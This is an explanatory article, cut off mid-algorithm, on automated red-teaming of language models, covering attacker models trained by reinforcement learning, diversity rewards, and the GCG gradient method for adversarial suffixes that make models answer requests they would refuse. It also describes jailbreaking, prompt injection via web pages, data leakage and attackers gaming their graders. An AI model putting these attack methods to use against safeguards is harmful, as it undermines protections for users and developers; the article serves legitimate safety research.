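# Automated Red-Teaming with Language Models and Gradient-Based Adversarial Suffixes, and Their Use for Other Objectives

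## What automated red-teaming searches for, and what an optimiser needs

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system behave in ways its developers do not want. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to Cold War simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary. The practice later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning. The paper compares ordinary evaluation of a language model to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

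People can red-team a chatbot by hand, typing prompts until something goes wrong. In automated red-teaming, a program does the searching. Two lines of research have shaped it. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write test questions for another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a short run of text that changes the model's response when added to a prompt. The questions are readable and the suffixes are mostly gibberish, but both methods are forms of optimisation, in which a program tries to raise or lower a number that a researcher chose.

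### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats, which is why the same prompt can lead to different responses. The probability of a whole text *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

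$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose a three-token text has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its probability is 0.01 and its negative log probability is about 4.6. The negative log probability falls towards zero as the text becomes more probable, which makes it a convenient loss (a number for an optimiser to minimise). When the researcher has chosen the text in advance, it is called the target-text loss.

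After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes refusal training as teaching the model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a scheme that scores the response instead. It penalises responses that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards the rest for helpfulness. This probably makes an attacker's success harder to measure. A compliant opening from a refusal-trained model is decent evidence that the attack worked, but a model trained the newer way can open helpfully and still leave out the dangerous part. A tester therefore has to score the whole response.

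### What the searcher can see

With white-box access, a searcher can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any internal number would change the output. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and observe the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access by whether the interface returns token probabilities along with the text or the text alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

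The owners of a commercial model can run white-box attacks on it even if they keep the weights private. NIST gives the main reason to do so, which is to test the system against the worst-case adversary. An outsider can run the search on a model with public weights and then try the result on a private one.

### One problem with four parts

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the attacker's problem in a general form:

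$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The formula describes a search among the permitted inputs Φ for the *x* to which the target model's responses *y* score highest on average. *R* is any function that gives a response a number. If *R* is a well-calibrated judge's estimate of the probability that a response is harmful, the average is the probability that the target model responds harmfully to *x*. If *R* is 1 for one chosen text and 0 for everything else, the average is the probability of that text, and maximising it is the same as minimising the target-text loss. The formula isn't specific to harm. Geisler and colleagues point out that a different *R* would turn the same search to factuality, or to unlearning (whether a model has really lost information that its developers tried to remove).

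Anyone applying the formula has to settle four things: what to search over, the objective *R*, the optimiser and the constraint Φ.

The simplest search is over a single input. Another option is to search over the weights φ of an attacker model, $q_\phi$, which writes the inputs, and to choose φ to maximise the average score of the prompts it writes. Training the attacker takes more compute than finding one string, but the trained attacker can keep producing new ones. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searches over attack programs instead. A coding agent edits a program, a fixed harness scores the attacks that the program produces, and the agent edits again. On held-out target models, this raised the average attack success rate by 17.0 percentage points over the strongest baseline, which suggests that rewording prompts within one fixed strategy is a narrow way to search.

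The objective can be almost anything a program can score. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six scores, including one for reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task) and one for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The objective is where a search most easily goes wrong, because an optimiser will exploit any gap between the score and what the researcher meant it to measure. If a judge wrongly scores medical advice as harmful, the search will find prompts that elicit medical advice. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for this reason.

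Nasr and colleagues divide optimisers into gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search methods such as genetic algorithms, and human testers. All four repeat the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating. Using attacks from these families, the researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three.

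Constraints keep the prompts a search finds useful. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed natural language because ordinary users might type it, whereas they wouldn't stumble on a string of random characters. Other researchers care about prompt length, or about finding many different failures rather than the same one repeatedly. Such requirements can be set as either constraints or objectives. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* imposes a hard cap on the number of prompts, while *REPRO* (2026) treats prompt length and ease of detection as objectives to minimise, alongside the objective of success. A researcher can forbid long prompts or penalise them, and a penalty is often easier to optimise.

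### Why a gradient is only a hint

Image classifiers are easier to attack with gradients than language models are. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can compute the gradient and change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one with another. There are also too many combinations to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 2, a 20-token suffix has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible settings. Even testing every single-token change to one suffix would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

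A trick gets a gradient anyway. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpretability, explains that this lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. A lookup has no derivative, but a multiplication does. One backward pass through the model (the computation that produces gradients) is then enough to estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap. For replacing token *w* by token *w′*, with embeddings $e_w$ and $e_{w'}$, the estimated change in the loss *L* is

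$$\Delta L\approx(e_{w'}-e_{w})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}L$$

This is a straight-line approximation around the current token. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that such approximations are most accurate close to their starting point, and the embedding of a different token may be far away. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) likewise describes a gap between the gradient and the real effect of a replacement. The usual practice is therefore to use the gradient to choose a shortlist of replacements, run the model on each, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) says that token-level attacks typically use gradients "only as guidance". It contrasts these with embedding-level attacks, which avoid the problem by changing the embeddings directly. However, the changed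 embeddings usually match no token, so the result can't be typed into a chatbot.

### Learning from scores alone

Training an attacker model avoids differentiating through text altogether. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts itself to make the better-paid actions more frequent. Here an action is writing a prompt, and the reward is the score of the target model's response. The prompts are discrete but the attacker's weights are not, so the average reward *J* has a gradient with respect to them, known as the policy gradient:

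$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(x)\big]$$

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in this kind of formula, the gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more likely, and the reward measures how good the action was. Updating the attacker with the product of the two, averaged over many attempts, shifts it towards prompts that scored well. The target model contributes only a score, so black-box access is enough.

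In practice the estimate is noisy, so researchers usually subtract a baseline such as the average reward. If the attacker writes four prompts that score 0, 0, 1 and 0, the baseline is 0.25. The successful prompt gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all four score 0, the attacker learns nothing from the batch. This is a serious problem when the target model almost never fails, and is one reason to start with an attacker that already succeeds occasionally.

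The formula also doesn't reward variety, so an attacker that finds one pattern that works can maximise its reward by repeating it. This is called mode collapse. The common remedy is a KL penalty, which reduces the attacker's reward as its output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the attacker from before training. If the reference model writes fluent and varied text, the penalty pushes the attacker towards doing the same.

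### Before 2022

People wrote most early tests of language models by hand or generated them from hand-written templates. Perez and colleagues cite one project that trained a model to generate tests, but even that needed about 50,000 hand-written examples. Manual testing can only find what someone thinks to try. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse before releasing it in 2016, but had to take it down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

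Gradient search over text started with classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a character-level model that sorted news stories into four topics. They used the gradient with respect to the one-hot input to estimate the best single-character change from one forward and one backward pass, then combined changes with a beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions at once. The attack needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average, and the median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two points. Attacking with whole words was much harder because changing a word can change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only close substitutes, and one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on just 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Training the news classifier on character-level adversarial examples cut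 the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

HotFlip tailored its changes to each input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short sequence that would work on any input, by minimising the average loss over a whole dataset. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. Against a classifier of film reviews, a one-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, three words to 29.1% and ten words to 13%. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, single words cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. The effective words matched known biases in the dataset, so the attack also helped diagnose what the models had learned. Wallace and colleagues also remarked that "the only task-specific component is the loss function".

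A year later, two members of that team co-wrote *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used a variant of the trigger search to draw knowledge out of models that fill in blanks. Its objective was the probability of the *correct* answer. On a test of factual recall, its prompts ranked the right answer first 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. On film reviews, BERT, an early Google language model, was 63.2% accurate with a hand-written prompt and 82.3% accurate with a prompt found by the search. Shin and colleagues argue that a prompt gives a lower bound on what a model knows, so a better prompt raises the bound. This seems mostly right, but the search learns from labelled examples, so some of the gain could come from patterns in those examples rather than from knowledge already in the model.

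Both of these results are called "transfer", but they are different. Wallace and colleagues built their SNLI triggers on two models and tested them on a third that the search had not used. The third model's accuracy on the same kind of pair fell by about 90 points, slightly more than for the original two. This is transfer in the strict sense, where an input found on one model works on another. It differs from universality, which NIST defines as working across many separate queries, and from the "cross-environment transfer" that *REPRO* measures, in which an attack has to work under different system prompts. With AutoPrompt, the method was applied to an objective it was not built for, which is better called reuse. Neither implies the other. A search method can be reusable for any objective that a program can compute, even if none of the strings it finds works on a second model.

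## Perez et al. (2022): a language model that writes test questions for a chatbot

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to find a chatbot's failures before its users did, and to find enough of them to see what they had in common. Their target model was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which is the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher with a hand-written prompt before each conversation to make it reply as a chatbot.

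In this method, an attacker model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability *r* that the answer is offensive. The attacker and the target were both Gopher, with different prompts. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, which the team fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD), a set of conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. An answer counted as offensive if *r* was at least 0.5. The method needs only black-box access to the target model and the classifier, and a few lines of code could replace the classifier.

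### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest generator is zero-shot, meaning that the attacker sees no examples. The team gave Gopher a line announcing a list of questions to ask someone, followed by "1.", and let it continue. They cut each output off after the first question mark, discarded duplicates, and sampled until they had 0.5 million questions. Although nothing in this procedure aims at offensive answers, the classifier labeled 3.7% of the replies offensive, a total of 18,444 failures.

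Stochastic few-shot generation reuses those results. The attacker gets the same prompt, but with five of the zero-shot questions already filled in as the start of the list. The program draws each example with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,r/T},\qquad T=\tfrac{1}{10}$$

where *r* is the classifier's score for the answer that the question received. At this temperature, a question whose answer scored 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to appear as one whose answer scored 0.5. The attacker then tends to write more questions like the ones that worked, and its weights never change.

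Supervised learning does change the attacker's weights. The team fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive answers and kept the rest for validation. They trained for only one pass through the data, because more passes would have pushed the attacker towards memorising the questions.

Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker. The reward for a question was −log(1 − *r*), or a flat −3 if the output had no question mark. This reward is 0.7 when *r* is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Moving the classifier from 90% to 99% confidence therefore earns the attacker as much as moving it from 0 to 90%, so there is always a reason to push a successful pattern further. To hold the attacker back, the team added a KL penalty that measures its distance from the fine-tuned model it started as, *q*<sub>SL</sub>:

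$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi\,\|\,q_{\text{SL}})$$

They tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. A smaller α leaves the attacker freer to chase reward.

### Difficulty against diversity

Perez and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of questions that drew an offensive reply. They measured diversity mainly by Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question's wording overlaps with the other questions, so a high score means the questions are repetitive. The BAD row gives the results for 2,598 opening questions that people wrote.

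| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

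At the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often produced an answer about spying on people. This narrowing onto one kind of question is called mode collapse. The attacker was very good at maximising the average score but much less impressive as a test of the chatbot, since most of the failures it found were the same one repeated thousands of times.

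The collapse was also fairly sudden. Between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35, the share of distinct three-word sequences in the questions fell from 60.5% to 33.3%. A researcher tuning the penalty has a narrow range to work in and probably can't know in advance where that range is.

Stochastic few-shot generation also produced difficult questions, without reinforcement learning or any other training. With *T* lowered to 0.001, a 7-billion-parameter attacker using this method drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7, beating the human-written questions on both measures. However, 36.1% of its questions were themselves offensive, which makes them less useful for finding out how the chatbot treats polite users.

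The attacker model's questions were most comparable to people's at α = 0.4, where they were about as difficult and as varied as those in BAD. But people wrote offensive questions far more often, while the model more often got an offensive answer from an innocent question. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies most strongly associated with offence, 37 never appeared in BAD. Perez and colleagues took this as evidence that automated testing complements manual testing. It is decent evidence, though some of the difference must come from BAD's workers having talked to other chatbots.

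### What people do differently

Anthropic ran a much larger manual exercise in the same year. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and tried to make them behave badly. Most of the workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the total cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, which is about $1.50 per attack. At that price, half a million attacks would cost around $770,000.

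The crowdworkers' attacks also showed a version of mode collapse. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some filled in a template repeatedly, asking for insulting terms for one group after another. Anthropic paid per conversation, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn money. Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When they rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement on a five-point scale was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it only to 0.49. A classifier trained on such labels will inherit some of this disagreement.

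People can change the kind of attack. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, an approach missing from the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers also never asked for malicious code, although the models could write Python.

Ganguli and colleagues left a direct comparison with automated methods to future work, and a fair one is still hard to make. Nasr and colleagues point out that human attackers range from beginners to experts, so an average over all of them understates what a skilled one can do, while an automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts. Evidence from 2025 suggests that people and automated methods each find attacks the other misses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often overlook the unnatural inputs that gradient search finds, but automated pipelines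 had missed some effective human tricks, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared success rates challenge by challenge and found that automation did better on most, especially those that called for systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a new idea.

### The same pipeline with other objectives

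After testing for offensive language, Perez and colleagues reused the same 0.5 million questions and answers, replacing the classifier with a check for copied text. They counted a reply as a failure if it shared 13 consecutive words with Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 such replies. In 821 of these, the copied passage occurred exactly once in the training data, which suggests that a model can leak text that isn't widely repeated. Some replies quoted text on request, but in others the chatbot presented someone else's words as its own, including one blogger's list of favourite books.

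To look for contact details, the team changed the attacker's prompt to request questions about phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses or US Social Security numbers. They generated 100,000 questions for each type and searched the replies with pattern-matching code.

- Phone numbers appeared in 3,206 replies. Of 2,790 distinct numbers, 479 were in the training data, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave a real hospital's number as its own.
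- Email addresses appeared in 11,683 replies. Of 5,696 distinct addresses, 749 were in the training data, and some belonged to real people.
- Social Security numbers appeared in 1,006 replies. Only 32 of the 825 distinct numbers were in the training data, and all but one of those looked fake.
- One reply contained a home address, which the chatbot seems to have made up.

Most of these details were made up, but a made-up phone number can still belong to a real person. The zero-shot questions about home addresses produced nothing worrying in 100,000 attempts, which is evidence that questions of that kind carry low risk.

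A single answer can't show bias between groups, so the team compared the chatbot's replies about many groups. They started from 31 groups of people and had the attacker extend the list to 10,000. Separately, the attacker turned 20 offensive questions from BAD into 100,000 templates with a blank for the group's name, so that the same questions could be asked about every group. A group's score is the share of replies that are offensive. The chatbot spoke well of Jainist people and Sufi Muslims, and was often offensive about white men and other majority groups. Perez and colleagues blamed the hand-written chatbot prompt, which they thought made the model favour minorities whose values matched it. A hand-written list of groups might have missed this, since people usually test for bias against minorities. However, the generated list also contained some poor entries, such as gnomes and people who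 like brunch.

Finally, the team let the attacker and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns, generating 4,000 dialogues with each method. With every adversarial method, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, and a run of offensive replies made another one more likely. Perez et al. concluded that a system should end an offensive conversation as early as possible. This seems sensible, but the correlation is somewhat weaker evidence for it than it appears, because some conversations are about unpleasant subjects from the start and would show runs of offensive replies even if no reply influenced the next.

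The team changed the attacker's prompt, the scoring rule and the unit being scored between tests, but always used the same loop of generating questions, answering them and checking the answers. Researchers have since used model-written tests to look for falsehood, sycophancy and deception.

### Why the questions had to be readable

Gradient search over text already existed in 2022, but Perez and colleagues decided against it because they wanted questions that ordinary users might ask and failures they could learn from. Gradient search can produce strings of random characters, and it's hard to see what fix such a string would suggest. The team grouped the 18,444 failing zero-shot questions into 100 clusters by the words they used, and the clusters pointed to specific weaknesses. One contained questions about what the chatbot would do if there were no consequences, and the chatbot tended to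 play along. The obvious fix is to add examples to its training data or prompt in which a speaker rejects the premise. The team also traced one of the chatbot's replies, a joke about dyslexic people, to the training data, where it occurred 546 times and could be deleted.

Readable prompts also gave Perez et al. control over the topic, because a researcher can ask a language model for questions about phone numbers, for example. They were open to using gradients too. They noted that a developer's own testers, unlike most outside attackers, can see inside the model, and they encouraged others to develop white-box methods that produce realistic text.

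### Where the method can mislead

The pipeline depends on the classifier. On BAD, the classifier agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time, but we can't infer from this how many of the 18,444 failures were real, since the zero-shot questions were much milder than BAD's. False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but missed failures are worse because nobody will look at them. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply offensive catches more of these failures but also causes more false alarms. Perez and colleagues advised having people or other classifiers check what the search finds.

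They also found that their classifier relied on an irrelevant cue. It labelled the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In BAD, the human always spoke first, so the odd-numbered turns came from people who were trying to cause trouble. The classifier had learned to treat an odd-numbered position as a sign of offensiveness. When they put "Hello" in front of the conversation, each question moved to an even-numbered turn, and the share of questions labelled offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. The cue was harmless once they had noticed it, but a reinforcement-learning attacker could have exploited a quirk like this.

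The attacker's questions are biased toward some subjects and groups, and they cover a topic poorly if the attacker's training data did. Generating hundreds of thousands of questions helps. Prompting for neglected topics also helps, but someone has to think of those topics first. If the attacker finds no failures, that result therefore applies only to the distribution of questions it wrote. Perez et al. warned against relying on the method to find every failure. They also suggested training the attacker and the target model jointly, so that each improves against the other. GPT-Red (2026) takes this approach.

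### Paying the attacker for novelty

Raising the KL penalty is an unsatisfying cure for mode collapse, because it works by keeping the attacker close to a model that wasn't very good at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, argued that the objective itself was incomplete, because nothing in it rewards a new question over an old one. They borrowed a remedy from research on exploration in reinforcement learning and paid the attacker for novelty:

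$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log q_\phi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

*R* scores how toxic the target model's response *y* is, and the KL term keeps the questions fluent. The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for questions the attacker was unlikely to write, so it pushes the attacker to spread its probability more widely. The two *B* terms are novelty rewards. One is the negative of Self-BLEU, which penalises a question for sharing phrases with questions from earlier in training. The other compares sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and penalises a question for meaning the same thing as earlier ones.

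An attacker that picks at random from ten old questions has some entropy, but it never produces a new question. The novelty rewards use a record of everything the attacker has written, so the reward for a question shrinks each time the attacker repeats it.

Hong and colleagues tested this with a very small attacker, a 137-million-parameter GPT-2. When the task was to continue film reviews, the novelty rewards made the questions much more varied and about as effective as those from ordinary reinforcement learning. Against two instruction-following models, the questions were also more effective, presumably because exploring helped the attacker find weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. The researchers tried the simpler remedies too. No setting of the KL penalty matched the novelty rewards on both variety and effectiveness. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 increased variety but still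 fell far short of the novelty rewards. The entropy bonus alone had no effect on Self-BLEU.

Their most striking result is less convincing. Llama 2's developers had reported that its 7-billion-parameter chat model gave no toxic responses on a standard test, but the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier labeled toxic. Most of the four examples in the paper's main text look like classifier errors. In one, which the classifier scored at 94%, the chatbot tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model. Few people would call that toxic. Novelty rewards could easily make this problem worse, since an attacker that has to keep finding new successes will also find new classifier errors.

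*DiveR-CT* (2024) makes a different criticism, that novelty rewards based on past questions encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

### Separating the goal from the tactic

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides the attacker's job into two steps. First, a language model generates a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting human-made attacks from an earlier dataset. Then reinforcement learning trains an attacker to achieve the goal it is given. Much of the variety comes from the list, so the attacker only has to achieve each goal.

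Every goal comes with its own judge. The language model writes a yes-or-no question to go with the goal, such as whether a text urges daily exercise, and a second model's probability of answering "yes" becomes the score. The full reward multiplies four terms:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{few-shot}}\times R_{\text{div}}\times R_{\text{len}}$$

The first term is attack success. The few-shot term rewards resemblance to an example attack for the same goal, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. The diversity term applies when the attacker makes several attempts in a row, and rewards each attempt for differing from the previous ones. The researchers added the length term because they noticed that the attacker could look more diverse by padding its attacks with arbitrary text. The reward multiplies the terms instead of adding them, so a very low score on one makes the whole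 reward low, and the attacker can't easily neglect any of them.

The diversity term needed one more refinement. Two attacks can use the same trick and still look different to an embedding model because they ask for different things. Beutel and colleagues used the embeddings of the goals to define a "goal subspace", the directions in which an embedding moves when the goal changes. With *P* as the projection onto that subspace and φ(*x*) as the embedding of attack *x*, they kept what was left over:

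$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)P$$

The diversity reward is then 1 minus the similarity between the new attack and the most similar earlier one, using only this style part.

They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They first tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine whether an attack succeeded. The diversity columns are based on embedding similarity, and higher numbers mean more varied attacks.

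| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity (Hong and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Per-goal judge and few-shot reward | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, general diversity reward | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style diversity reward | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

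Plain reinforcement learning collapsed almost completely, as it had in 2022. The new method recovered most of the lost variety in style, with a moderately lower success rate. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain, because each figure is an average of only three training runs. The curiosity attacker's success rate had a spread of 0.42, so its average is a poor predictor of a fourth run.

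A bigger problem is that the success column counts any response that set off the moderation classifier, whether or not it was related to the assigned goal. Under the per-goal judges, the success rate fell to 0.15 for the single-attempt attacker and to 0.03 for the attackers that made several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to ignore their goals, probably because the success term for jailbreaks was the average of the moderation score and the per-goal score. An attacker could get half of the success term by setting off the moderation classifier alone.

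The second test, on prompt injection, avoided this conflict. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model from its assigned task. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, because a reply that is right for one user may be wrong for another. The success term therefore depended only on the per-goal judge. An untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the single-attempt attacker 32%, and the full method 35%. Style diversity was 0.62 for the full method and 0.56 for the single-attempt attacker. These numbers are smaller than in the jailbreaking test, but they are better evidence that splitting up the task works. Beutel and colleagues acknowledged that results varied considerably between runs, and that an attacker might be fooling the grader instead of defeating the target model.

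### Collapse in newer attackers

Mode collapse also occurs with a different training algorithm. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers at Microsoft with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attack relative to others written for the same goal. Their best attacker drew harmful responses from GPT-4.1 on about 90% of goals in two standard tests. But when attackers trained against a defender that was also learning, they settled on a narrow set of framings. The researchers tried two techniques that keep a model's choice of tokens random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other stabilised the randomness but did not change the dominant strategy. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues found about the entropy bonus. The same trick can be worded in many ways, so an attacker's tokens can be quite unpredictable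 even when its strategy stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested rewarding new strategies directly.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), later work from Microsoft, measured this narrowing in three training runs. The attackers ended with 61% to 63% of their original diversity, measured by embeddings, while their success rate kept rising. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause and found that by the end of one run, 83% to 88% of the attacks opened with the same four words, a pattern similar to the "invisible" questions.

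Tava froze the defender to test whether the attacker's diversity fell because the defender had learned to block all but a few attacks. Diversity still fell, and it fell sooner. After 12 attacker updates it was at 50% of its starting value, compared with 89% when the defender was learning, and after 24 the two runs were close together. The defender therefore can't be the main cause. The difference in timing is less certain, because Tava ran each condition only once and the two runs had already diverged before the defender's first update.

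A reward that counts only success more likely caused the collapse. From the first round, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set, so each update favoured a narrower range than the attacker had just produced. Tava's measurements also suggest that a tester who looks only at shared phrases could miss the collapse. The attacks for a given goal became about half as varied when measured by embeddings, but the overlap in their three-word sequences barely changed. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity attacker's attacks looked varied by their metrics but fairly uniform to a human reader.

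Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, use a more selective diversity reward. It rewards variety only among attacks that already succeed, so an attacker gets no reward for failing in new ways. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal and raised it on unfamiliar ones. The term also made training unstable. The attacker's success rate collapsed with the settings that had worked best without the term, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

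## Zou et al. (2023): suffixes found by following gradients

Zou et al. used the gradient-based approach that Perez et al. had decided against. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds about 20 tokens after it, chosen to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

The method combines a target text for the start of the response, a search algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and a way to optimise one suffix over many requests and several models at once. All three had close precedents, and Zou et al. credit their success to the combination. The result was still surprising, because earlier in 2023 a team that included two of the same researchers had reported that automatic search over text couldn't reliably break chat models.

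### The target text

GCG minimises the target-text loss. For a request *x*, a suffix *s* and a target text *y*\*, with ⊕ for joining two texts, the loss is

$$L(s)=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x\oplus s)$$

The target is an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a request to write a poem about rust, the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rust". The loss covers only this opening. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had started to comply would usually continue, because a refusal is unlikely to follow "Sure, here is".

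Zou et al. considered two other targets. The first was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign the chosen one a low probability even when it would comply. A complete answer also can't be reused for other requests. The second was the single word "Sure", but a suffix could elicit that by, for example, telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target ties the agreement to that request. The affirmative opening is still only a proxy for compliance, since a model can write it and then refuse, so REINFORCE-GCG (2025) replaces it with a judge's score.

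### The search, line by line

GCG gets its estimates from the one-hot trick that HotFlip and AutoPrompt used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out what the gradient contains. Let $E_{vi}$ be the one-hot entry for token *v* at position *i*, $e_i$ the embedding of the token now at that position, and $e_v$ the embedding of *v*. By the chain rule,

$$g_{vi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{vi}}=e_v^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L$$

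The current token's share of the estimated change is identical for every candidate at a position, so GCG can rank candidates by $g_{vi}$ alone, with the most negative first. The algorithm is then short:

1. Start with a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run the target model on the request, the suffix and the target text. Compute the loss, then run one backward pass to get $g_{vi}$ for every token at every position.
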